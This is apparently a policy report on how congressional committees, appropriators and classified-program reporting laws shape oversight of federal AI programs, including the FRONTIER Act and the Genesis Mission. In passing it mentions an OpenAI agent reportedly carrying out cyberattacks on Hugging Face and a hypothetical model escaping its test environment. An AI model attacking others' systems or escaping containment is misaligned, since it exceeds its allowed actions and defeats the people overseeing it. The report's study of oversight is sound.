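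King chose this committee because people in Congress considered it the most expansionist in the House, so his figures show how far a committee can grow without a rule change, but not how far most committees do. A chairman's ambition also mattered less than one might expect. John Dingell, who was famous for acquiring jurisdiction, expanded the committee's subjects in the 1980s at almost the same rate as Oren Harris, whom some dismissed as unaggressive, did from 1957 to 1965. King's explanation is that the committee's subjects are so broad that almost any new issue is close to one of them.

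Broad jurisdiction also helps the House Committee on Energy and Commerce gain control of AI issues. The committee describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. In September 2026, its environment subcommittee, which had long handled drinking water, held a hearing on drinking water legislation that also dealt with the water needs of data centers. The subcommittee thus acquired a small part of AI policy.

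Committees' subjects have come to overlap more as new issues have appeared. *The Evolution of Legislative Jurisdictions* (2000), by Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and Michael MacLeod, sorted congressional hearings since the Second World War by topic and found that committees increasingly shared topics. Counting hearings can overstate the overlap, however, because several committees can hold hearings on a subject even if only one receives the bills.

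Political scientists disagree about how much formal reform matters. King argues that it mostly records gains that committees have already made. In the late 1970s, Energy and Commerce took up solar power, synthetic fuels and energy conservation when no other committee controlled them, and the House's 1980 reform then wrote the committee's energy claims into the rules. *Intended Consequences* (Adler and Wilkerson 2008) disputes this view and gives collective reforms a larger role in deciding who controls an issue. The House could add AI to its rules in January 2027. If King is right, the new wording would mostly confirm the claims of whichever committees already handled AI bills.

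### Drafting the bill and holding early hearings

A sponsor who wants a particular committee to receive a bill can write it to fit that committee's jurisdiction by repeating words from the committee's entry in the rules, amending a law the committee already handles, or giving new duties to an agency it oversees. The sponsor may also leave out provisions that would give another committee a claim. For example, if a bill charged AI companies for the cost of testing their models and the parliamentarian considered the charge a tax rather than a fee, the House's tax committee, Ways and Means, would have a claim to the bill.

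Writing a bill to win jurisdiction over it can change the policy itself. In the mathematical model in *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo 2011), members sometimes obtain jurisdiction by proposing a policy other than the one they most want. The model also implies that fights over jurisdiction generally produce more moderate policy. De Figueiredo examined these results only against proposals on internet intellectual property from 1999 and 2000, which is a narrow test. Still, the argument gives a reason to think that these fights do more than cause delay. It also suggests a safety risk, because a sponsor might put an office for testing AI models in an agency that the sponsor's committee oversees, even if another agency had better testers.

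Hearings are easier to control. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argue in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that chairs use hearings without a bill to claim new issues and to push reluctant rival committees into acting, because strict jurisdictional rules apply only when a committee considers legislation. Several House committees have held hearings on AI. In June 2025, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee examined AI's uses in communications (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI in the Everyday*, 2025). House Judiciary heard from the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who urged Congress to stop state AI rules from reaching beyond the states' own borders.

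Hearings without bills give a committee a public record and a staff that knows the subject, but they don't set a binding precedent, so King left them out of his figures.

### Letters, sequential referral and the defense bill

When a bill touches a second committee's subjects, that committee's chair can insist on considering it or let it go ahead. A chair who lets it go ahead usually writes to the first committee's chair, stating that the second committee will not act on the bill, that this doesn't weaken its jurisdiction, and that it expects seats on any conference committee (the temporary panel that reconciles House and Senate versions). The first committee's chair writes back to agree, and the two publish their letters in the committee report or the Congressional Record. This speeds up the bill, but the members who know most about some of its provisions may never examine them in committee.

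Committees can also agree on a boundary in advance through a memorandum of understanding. The Speaker and the parliamentarian usually respect these agreements when they refer bills, according to the House Rules Committee's guide *House Committee Referrals*. The House Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee have made such agreements about energy. A similar agreement for AI might give research and model testing to House Science and the regulation of companies to Energy and Commerce.

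A chair who wants to change a bill can instead demand sequential referral, which gives the second committee a turn after the first has reported the bill. Near the end of a two-year Congress, even a few weeks' delay can kill a bill, because unfinished bills expire when the Congress ends. The second chair can therefore threaten delay to get provisions rewritten. Sequential referral does not give the second committee control of the whole subject. King found that committees sharing a bill worked only on the parts within their own jurisdiction, because going further risked a challenge in the Rules Committee or on the floor.

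Members can use the NDAA to get around a committee that won't act. Because Congress passes it every year, they try to attach proposals that would struggle to get a vote of their own. Party leaders usually seek agreement on civilian provisions from the chairs of the committees that cover those subjects, and the chairs send letters to protect their claims to jurisdiction. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates civilian AI research across the government, became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, although much of its subject matter belonged to the House Science Committee.

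Adding AI proposals to the NDAA doesn't always work. In December 2025, negotiators left two prominent ones out of the final bill. One would have overridden state AI laws, and the other, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. In late November 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren were urging Congress to put tighter limits on chip exports in the next NDAA, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. Warren is the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, which has jurisdiction over export controls. The NDAA gives her a way to legislate on them without waiting for the committee's Republican chair.

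The House Science Committee has no annual bill as sure to pass as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). If the Energy Department's Office of Science ran a national AI program, the committee would have to find floor time for a separate bill to change the program's safety rules, or negotiate to have the changes included in the NDAA.

### The FRONTIER Act in 2026

The FRONTIER Act would regulate private AI companies, not create a national AI program. But the committees handling it are among those that would compete for control of a civilian program, and the Act's history shows how they divide a new subject.

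The bill's main sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, is a California Republican who sits on both House Science and Energy and Commerce. In January 2026, he said he planned a Great American AI Act that would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, into law, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on Energy and Commerce, released a draft that would also override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. That same month, House Science approved a separate bill to write CAISI into law.

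On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and other cosponsors. It was a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

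The bill's official purpose is federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and those words closely match Energy and Commerce's entry in the House rules. The sponsors may have chosen them to steer the referral, or because Congress's power to regulate companies rests mainly on its constitutional authority over interstate commerce, or both. Either way, the referral recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits King's account. The bill went to Energy and Commerce and additionally to House Science, for a period the Speaker would determine later.

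Brett Guthrie, the chair of Energy and Commerce, sounded encouraging at first. On July 1, three weeks before the bill was introduced, he said that Congress needed an AI framework before the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). Then an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

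On September 16, Guthrie declined to set a date for a vote. He did not rule out action but said that "a bill of that magnitude needs work", according to a Politico report that Mark (2026) reposted in *No AI regulation until next year*. He added that a vote might not come until 2027 and again described the bill as a starting point. Faisal later wrote that Guthrie had said the bill would no longer advance, but Guthrie's quoted words were milder.

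Trahan and Obernolte released a revised outline in November. As Faisal describes it, the bill would now create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to submit to outside evaluations, and the government could order them to correct serious risks they had left unaddressed.

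If the new office were outside NIST, the House Science Committee would lose its explicit claim to oversee it. The CAISI bill and the revised FRONTIER Act could therefore put similar work, testing advanced models for danger, under different House committees. The revised act would also let senators question the official in charge at a confirmation hearing, which the head of CAISI does not face.

Three other members, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of a rival proposal on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

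### Did turf or disagreement cause the delay?

Turf battles between committees appear to be one of several obstacles to AI regulation. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported in late November that bipartisan efforts to regulate AI were gaining momentum but that slow procedure and turf battles were holding them back. Faisal goes further and blames turf fights instead of policy, but the same article describes disagreements over whether safety testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should override state laws. It also mentions President Trump's resistance to broad regulation.

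The delay to the FRONTIER Act in September is weak evidence of a turf fight. Energy and Commerce already had the lead, and House Science's additional claim did not prevent Guthrie from holding a vote. He said the bill needed work, though a chair who disliked sharing a bill might say the same. But members of the two committees were cooperating in public. On the same day, Trahan and Beyer led ten members in asking House leaders for urgent action, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), which identifies Beyer as a member of House Science.

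Policy was widely disputed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that Trump opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus. Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium. Some safety advocates also had objections. One group said the June draft, which would override state laws, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

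House Science's CAISI bill got further than the FRONTIER Act. The committee had a clear claim to the bill, which left less room for a fight over jurisdiction. The bill was also less contentious, because Congress can write an existing office into law without deciding whether companies must submit to testing or whether states may regulate them. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

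Bills that had already left committee are better evidence. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan and Beyer's group, apparently using a broader count, wrote in the letter that committees had reported "dozens" of bipartisan bills. A second committee can sometimes hold up a bill after the first has finished with it, but House leaders largely decide what reaches the floor, and they also controlled the calendar. The House left Washington early in September and did not plan to return until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

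In December 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws failed to get their proposal into the final text of the NDAA, even though the defense bill gave them a way around the usual committee process. Their failure also suggests disagreement over policy.

The new Congress will provide a partial test of whether Guthrie's doubts or a dispute over jurisdiction held back the FRONTIER Act. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is likely to replace Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce in January 2027. If the bill then moves quickly through the committee, Guthrie's doubts were probably the main obstacle there. If it stalls because House Science demands a larger role, the case that jurisdiction is the obstacle will be stronger.

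## How do the Appropriations committees control an AI program?

A president can start an AI program without a new law, but an agency can spend only what Congress has appropriated. The Appropriations committees therefore have a say in any federal program, even one that no authorizing committee has approved. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to speed up research with AI, is the best public example. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. A year later, Congress had not passed a law authorizing it, and the appropriators had rejected the White House's largest request for it.

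### Authorizing a program and funding it

An authorization often names an amount, but the appropriators don't have to provide it. If a law authorized $2 billion for AI research at the national laboratories and the spending act provided $200 million, the laboratories would get $200 million. Appropriators also fund programs that no law authorizes. House rules let a member object to such funding, but the House usually waives those rules, and many programs keep their funding for years after their authorizations lapse.

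Authorizing committees have more influence over some agencies' budgets than over others. Appropriations for the NNSA's nuclear weapons work typically match the amounts in the NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), so the Armed Services committees help set them. For intelligence agencies, the National Security Act of 1947 generally forbids spending on an activity unless Congress has specifically authorized the money for it. But appropriators usually get around this rule by declaring the intelligence money in their defense spending acts authorized until an intelligence authorization act passes.

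For the Office of Science, by contrast, the spending act is in most years the only law that sets the budget.

### From line items to classified annexes

The committees' simplest control is over how much money a program gets. A spending act divides an agency's money into accounts, and the committees divide those into lines for particular programs. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House wanted to cut the Office of Science's biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million. The House Appropriations Committee put the figure at $800 million. Members can see and change an AI program's budget if it has its own line, but if the agency pays for the program out of a dozen other lines, they first have to find out what it costs.

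Appropriators can also attach conditions to their funding. The House committee's bill, for example, would bar the Energy Department from using its funds to enforce a 2024 clean energy standard for federal buildings. A similar clause could stop a laboratory from training a larger AI model until independent testers had examined the previous one. Such conditions normally expire with the year's funding, so Congress would have to renew such a safety rule every year.

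An administration might also ignore a condition. In 2011, Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using its funds to work with China. The office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials anyway, because the Justice Department considered the ban an intrusion on the president's diplomatic powers. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the office had broken the law, but nobody faced charges.

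Most detailed instructions are in committee reports and in the explanatory statement that the two Appropriations committees issue with the final bill, rather than in the act itself. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these documents do not legally bind an agency when the act provides only a lump sum. The Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children that committee reports had repeatedly mentioned, and the Court let the closure stand.

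Congress can give an explanatory statement legal force by referring to it in the act, as it has done for years in Energy and Water Development acts. The fiscal 2024 act required the Energy Department to spend its money according to a table in the statement, but it did not give legal force to the instructions around the table.

An agency may also want to move money after the act passes. A transfer moves money between accounts and requires statutory authority, while a reprogramming moves it within an account. Under the 2024 act, the Energy Department had to notify both Appropriations committees and get their approval 30 days before changing any program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever was less. The approval requirement is constitutionally doubtful because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot control the executive through votes that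 bypass the president. Agencies mostly comply anyway to stay on good terms with the appropriators.

The House committee's 2027 bill keeps the reprogramming limits in law and forbids the Energy Department to use reprogrammed money to start anything new, as Kuo (2026) reports in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, a newsletter for biology societies. The Defense Department has more flexibility because recent defense spending acts have let it transfer $6 billion or more a year between accounts for unforeseen military needs, but not to anything Congress has refused to fund. An administration would therefore find it easier to expand an AI program quickly at the Defense Department than at the Energy Department.

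In June 2026, GAO reported that any Energy Department spending in fiscal 2025 beyond what Congress had appropriated would be illegal. The department's own budget figures showed less for wind and solar power, and more for water and geothermal energy, than Congress had provided. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member of House Science, warned Energy Secretary Chris Wright that department staff could face fines or prison (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Wright answered that the White House budget office was handling the matter. The legal limits on moving money are therefore weaker in practice, since the executive branch decides whether to punish its own officials.

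For secret programs, the committees put amounts and instructions in classified annexes that accompany the public bills. The public act may show only a large total, such as an Air Force procurement account that also pays for classified work. An annex, like a public explanatory statement, is legally binding only if the act makes it so. Intelligence authorization acts make a classified schedule of amounts binding in this way. A secret AI program could therefore have strict, binding spending limits, but only the few people with access to the annex would know if the agency exceeded them.

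### Where the Genesis Mission's money comes from

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, "Launching the Genesis Mission", on November 24, 2025. The order, reproduced in LegiList's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directs the energy secretary to build and run a platform that gives researchers access to supercomputers, AI models and data. It gives the president's science adviser "general leadership" of the mission, including coordination of other agencies, but it could not provide any money.

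The Energy Department already had some money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' main tax and spending law. In July 2025, the act gave it $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for AI at the NNSA. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), the department's under secretary for science, who directs the mission, told House Science that the law had provided what the department needed "to kickstart the Genesis Mission". But Congress passed the law four months before the executive order, so members had voted for AI research, not the Genesis Mission itself.

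The Appropriations committees did not write those provisions either. Congress passed the law through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster and lets authorizing committees draft the spending in their own areas. The NNSA can use its $115 million through fiscal 2029 without asking the appropriators for it. Reconciliation is a serious gap in the appropriators' control, although it generally requires one party to hold both chambers and the presidency.

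Most of the mission's early funding came from the Energy Department's regular appropriations, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. By July 2026, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited proposals for another $294 million. The 2025 law could have covered at most $265 million of this, less than half the total. IFP says the rest came from the Office of Science and from funds that the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing.

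On July 22, the mission expanded well beyond the Energy Department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies. It did not give an amount for each, but each agency's money comes from a known Appropriations subcommittee:

| Appropriations subcommittee | Participants it funds | Example of their announced work |
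|---|---|---|
| Energy and Water Development | Energy Department, including the NNSA | Improving the planning and operation of the power grid |
| Defense | Defense Department | Designing weapons components faster, with the NNSA |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, Education | National Institutes of Health; Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; the rest of the health department | Finding the causes of chronic disease |
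| Commerce, Justice, Science | NASA; National Science Foundation; NIST | Analyzing decades of data from space missions |
| Military Construction, Veterans Affairs | Department of Veterans Affairs | Detecting veterans' health risks earlier |
| Transportation, Housing and Urban Development | Transportation Department | Predicting when infrastructure needs repair |
| Interior, Environment | Interior Department; Environmental Protection Agency | Mapping minerals and supplying data on chemicals |
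| Agriculture | Agriculture Department | Turning biological research into commercial products |
| Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security | Detecting biological threats |

Nine of the 12 Appropriations subcommittees in each chamber control some of the mission's money. Before July, the Energy and Water Development subcommittees could examine nearly all of the mission's federal spending. Now no single subcommittee can set the mission's total budget. If one subcommittee cut its agencies' share, the White House could ask agencies under the other eight to contribute more.

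Congress also did not vote to give the mission $5 billion. That figure includes research awards and funding opportunities, and the agencies are also contributing datasets and the use of facilities. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion, largely in computing and access to their models, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). No subcommittee votes on the companies' contributions, so a program that ran mostly on donated computing would depend much less on Congress.

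### The fiscal 2027 dispute

In April 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department, which would oversee the mission and help build new AI supercomputers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the money would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes it as reallocated from the Office of Science. Both descriptions are understandable, because the infrastructure law was the formal source but the same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion.

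The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 20 by 34 votes to 25. The bill gave the new office no money, and the committee's report did not mention the office. The committee also rejected the cut to the Office of Science, which would get $8.5 billion instead of the requested $7.1 billion. The committee's chair, Tom Cole, still said the bill supported the Genesis Mission, and the committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists the mission among the AI efforts that the Office of Science's money would help pay for.

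The House report limited how the department could pay for the mission by directing it to keep Genesis projects in line with the original purpose of the programs that funded them, Kuo reports. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A separate office would have had its own budget line, which would have made some of those costs easier to see. By keeping the mission inside existing programs, the committee protected other research but became more dependent on the department's own accounting.

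The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft in November. Wilkinson reports that it recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. That is 39 percent of the $1.2 billion the White House wanted for the new office, but the figures aren't equivalent because the $1.2 billion would have been a separate budget, while the ceiling limits how much the three offices can spend on the mission. The committee put the ceiling in its explanatory statement, so it would be binding only if the final act referred to it.

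According to Wilkinson, both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request. Gil told her that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had spent months making the case to Congress for more. He said the mission could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

### What a stopgap does to an AI program

When Congress has not passed regular appropriations by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends the previous year's funding. The resolution normally keeps that year's conditions and bars agencies from starting new activities. Congress can add exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies. If Congress passes neither, agencies without other money must stop most of their work, though they can continue work that protects life and property.

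Congress left to campaign before finishing the fiscal 2027 bills. On September 1, the House cleared a resolution that extended funding into December, according to CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026). The Energy Department and its laboratories therefore continued at fiscal 2026 levels, and the Senate's proposed ceiling had no legal force.

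The Genesis Mission kept growing despite the stopgap. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that the department announced $159 million in new awards on October 8. These brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some of the money may have come from earlier years, because research funds often remain available until they are spent. But the awards show that a stopgap does little to slow a program funded from existing accounts. It is a bigger obstacle for a program that needs a new office or a new supercomputer.

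The stopgap was due to expire at midnight on December 11. In late November, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). The White House reportedly preferred March 31, while some Democrats wanted February. Congress still had not settled the matter on December 7. According to Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026), some members were proposing to combine the funding with the NDAA, but the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, opposed this and could block the usual procedure for a vote.

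If Congress passes another stopgap funding bill that lasts into February or March, the new Democratic majorities would decide the mission's 2027 budget. Several Democrats have accused the department of taking money from other science to pay for the mission.

### Did the mission take money from other research?

At the House Science hearing in June 2026, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, said the department was imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that the mission did not take money from the Office of Science's programs, because AI tools were useful in every scientific field. Zhang returned to the subject on November 20 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). By then there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the mission, which Gil disputed.

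Foster and Wright were partly arguing about different things. Spending money on AI that other biologists can use doesn't help a biologist who lost a grant to fund it. IFP's account and the department's own 2027 request both support Foster's basic point that the mission draws on existing research budgets. The request proposed cuts in biological and environmental research while "focusing support on the Genesis Mission". When a Democrat asked Wright about those cuts, he said the department was moving money to where it would have the most impact and gave better hurricane tracking through the mission as an example.

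None of this proves that the department broke the law, because the Office of Science may legally spend its computing budget on AI and Congress had not enacted the cuts. To show illegal diversion, investigators would need evidence that Genesis projects fell outside the purpose of the programs funding them, or that the department exceeded the limits on reprogramming. The cost details that the House appropriators requested would help determine whether either happened, and would show which other projects, if any, received less.

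### Hearings without a law

The House Science Committee, which has the clearest formal claim to jurisdiction over the department's civilian research, held a hearing on the mission on December 10, 2025, about two weeks after the executive order. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* (2025), its Republican chair welcomed the program and promised to promote the priorities the committee shared with the administration. Gil testified, accompanied by the directors of all 17 national laboratories, but Wright did not attend. The committee's Democrats issued a statement demanding that he appear regularly, saying that every energy secretary is obliged to do so regardless of party.

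Wright first appeared on June 10, 2026, more than 16 months after taking office. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked how the department would measure the mission's goal of doubling American research productivity within a decade. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country got $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion. Democrats spent much of the hearing on canceled clean energy grants and a disputed climate report.

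The safety of the AI models got little attention. In written testimony, Gil said the department was building and deploying "self-improving AI models", but he did not explain how the department would test them or who could stop their use. Babin did not raise the subject in his statement, and Zhang's account of the June hearing includes no question about it. Members may have asked in private. On the public record, though, the committee with the best claim to set safety rules for the mission mostly discussed the mission's promise, its cost and other disputes with the department.

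House Science could also have written a law. On December 2, 2025, Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act, which would give the executive order the force of law. It had two cosponsors, both Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). LegiList's *GENESIS Act* (2025) shows no action on the bill after its referral to House Science. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before January 3.

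The bill would protect the mission from a future president, who could otherwise revoke the order alone, but it would not fund the mission. A bill written by the committee could do more, such as require safety tests and regular reports to Congress. IFP suggests a quicker route in which appropriators ask for progress reports in the documents that accompany their bills. IFP suggests this for research results, but the same request could cover safety testing.

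### What a president can do by executive order

The Genesis Mission shows that a president can start a large civilian AI program quickly if an agency already has the staff, computers and flexible research money. Within eight months, the administration had added more than a dozen agencies and selected 278 projects without an authorizing law. Congress gained influence when the program needed money that the department couldn't find in its existing budget. The appropriators then rejected the new office and proposed a limit on the program's total funding. In effect, they were deciding the program's size and structure, which is normally the authorizing committees' work.

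That influence mostly concerned money. The House report's main instruction about the mission was meant to protect other programs' budgets. Neither that instruction nor the Senate's ceiling sets a safety standard for the models. Appropriators could require one as a condition of funding, but they have few staff for the number of programs they cover and must finish their bills every year. The evidence comes from a single year in which Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. A Congress less friendly to the president might have acted sooner or asked harder questions.

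### Why a secret program could be different

Nearly all of these facts are public because the Genesis Mission is mostly an open research program. The department publishes its budget requests and announces its awards. Organizations such as the American Geophysical Union and the American Institute of Physics follow individual budget lines on behalf of scientists, who complain when they lose funding. A secret program would have few such "fire alarms". The Manhattan Project, for example, ran for years on money that most members of Congress did not know they had approved.

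Members also have local reasons to follow the Genesis Mission, because the 17 laboratories and their partners are spread across the country. IFP warns that senators and representatives may resist funding that does not benefit their states or districts. Most members would have no local reason to ask about a classified project at one or two sites, even if they knew it existed.

Parts of the mission are already harder to follow. Gil told the House Science Committee that OpenAI had deployed one of its most powerful models on the NNSA's classified systems. The public record shows the NNSA received $115 million for AI, but not what the model does there.

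The Energy Department could begin the Genesis Mission with a few hundred million dollars from existing programs, but a secret project to build frontier models would soon outgrow such funding. Companies have spent more than $100 billion on new data centers, according to IFP, and even a much smaller government effort would need a large appropriation, most likely in a classified part of the defense budget. At least a few appropriators would therefore have to learn what the project cost, but they could approve the money without seeing any safety test results.

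## Who in Congress may be told about a classified program?

Several statutes require the executive branch to report classified work to particular committees, so appropriators would not be the only members of Congress with a right to hear about a secret AI project. Which statute applies depends on the agency in charge and sometimes on the purpose of the work. Depending on the statute, more than 200 members could learn of a program, or only four.

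### Intelligence activities

*General congressional oversight provisions* (50 U.S.C. 3091) requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning, and to report illegal activities promptly. The committees have no veto, so an agency can go ahead with work they oppose.

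Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved. Either committee can also request documents, including the legal basis for an activity. The duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, so agencies have some room to withhold details. Under Section 3091, however, an agency cannot withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

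Under a 2017 intelligence directive, each agency also determines which of its activities are significant enough that it must report them, and then generally has 14 days to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The directive's examples include collection techniques that depart sharply from earlier ones. An NSA model that broke into foreign networks to collect messages would probably qualify. A model's escape from its test environment would be a less clear case, because the NSA might report it as a significant intelligence failure or treat it as an ordinary computer security problem.

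Intelligence agencies put their most sensitive work in controlled access programs, which restrict information to people approved for each program. The U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* bars an agency from creating such a program until it has notified the intelligence committees, the Appropriations committees and the top leader of each party in each chamber. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders on every such program at least twice a year.

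In 2024, Congress began requiring agencies to give notice before transferring a capability out of these programs, unless an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization requires the move. If the NSA handed a model to a secret Defense Department program, the committees that had been following the model would therefore usually learn of the transfer.

The Armed Services committees do not automatically receive these notices. However, a 2021 provision in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* bars the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within those committees' jurisdiction. For an NSA model, the argument would then be over whether the program fell within Armed Services' jurisdiction.

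### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The statute allows notice to only the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) for covert action, but not for other secret programs. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093) defines covert action as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends to hide its role. The definition excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

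Building an AI model is therefore not in itself covert action, even if the project is secret. A lawyer might argue that a powerful enough model would change military conditions abroad, but the same might be true of a secret bomber, and Congress has separate reporting laws for secret military programs.

Using the model could count as covert action. If the CIA used it to spread propaganda in another country while hiding the American role, the president would first have to approve a "finding" that the operation was necessary for foreign policy and important to national security. A military cyberattack using the model would usually follow different rules, because a 2018 law treats secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. For the most sensitive of these operations, the defense secretary must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees within 48 hours.

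The president must normally report a finding to both intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the president may tell only the eight, plus any other congressional leaders he chooses. Several conditions apply:

- The president must give written reasons for limiting access.
- The other members of the intelligence committees must learn that the eight have received a finding, and must get a general description of it.
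- Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to the full committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The statute does not limit how often he can renew the restriction.
- If the president gives no advance notice to anyone, he must later inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited.

Congress created the arrangement in 1980, after President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* says that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested notifying a smaller group so that at least someone in Congress would know. In 2009, the House Intelligence Committee tried to let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to limit briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and in 2010 Congress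 settled for stronger conditions, including the 180-day review.

In practice, administrations have used small briefings more widely than the statute provides. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), they also brief the Gang of Eight on especially sensitive intelligence activities that are not covert action. Sometimes they brief only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, known as the "Gang of Four" or "Four Corners". No statute creates that group, but the CRS report *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) notes that briefing this group may in some cases satisfy section 3092. An administration might therefore brief four or eight members on an NSA model and claim to have met its duty. The other members of the intelligence committees would have a good argument that the law entitled them to be told too, but they could make it only if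 they learned that the program existed.

### Special access programs at the Defense Department

If the Defense Department wanted to build frontier models in unusual secrecy, it would probably set up a special access program, which restricts access more tightly than its classification level normally requires. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, *Special access programs*, the department must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, including the Defense appropriations subcommittees, and then wait 30 days before starting the program. The wait gives the committees time to object or threaten the program's funding, though the department does not need their approval.

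The department must also report every year. For a new program, it must justify the extra secrecy, estimate the total cost and identify similar programs. For each program in the budget, it must give a brief description, the major milestones, past costs and projected costs. None of these requirements concerns safety, so the department could meet them all without mentioning whether anyone had tested a model for dangerous abilities, or whether the model had failed. Section 119 also doesn't require the department to report significant failures, as intelligence agencies must.

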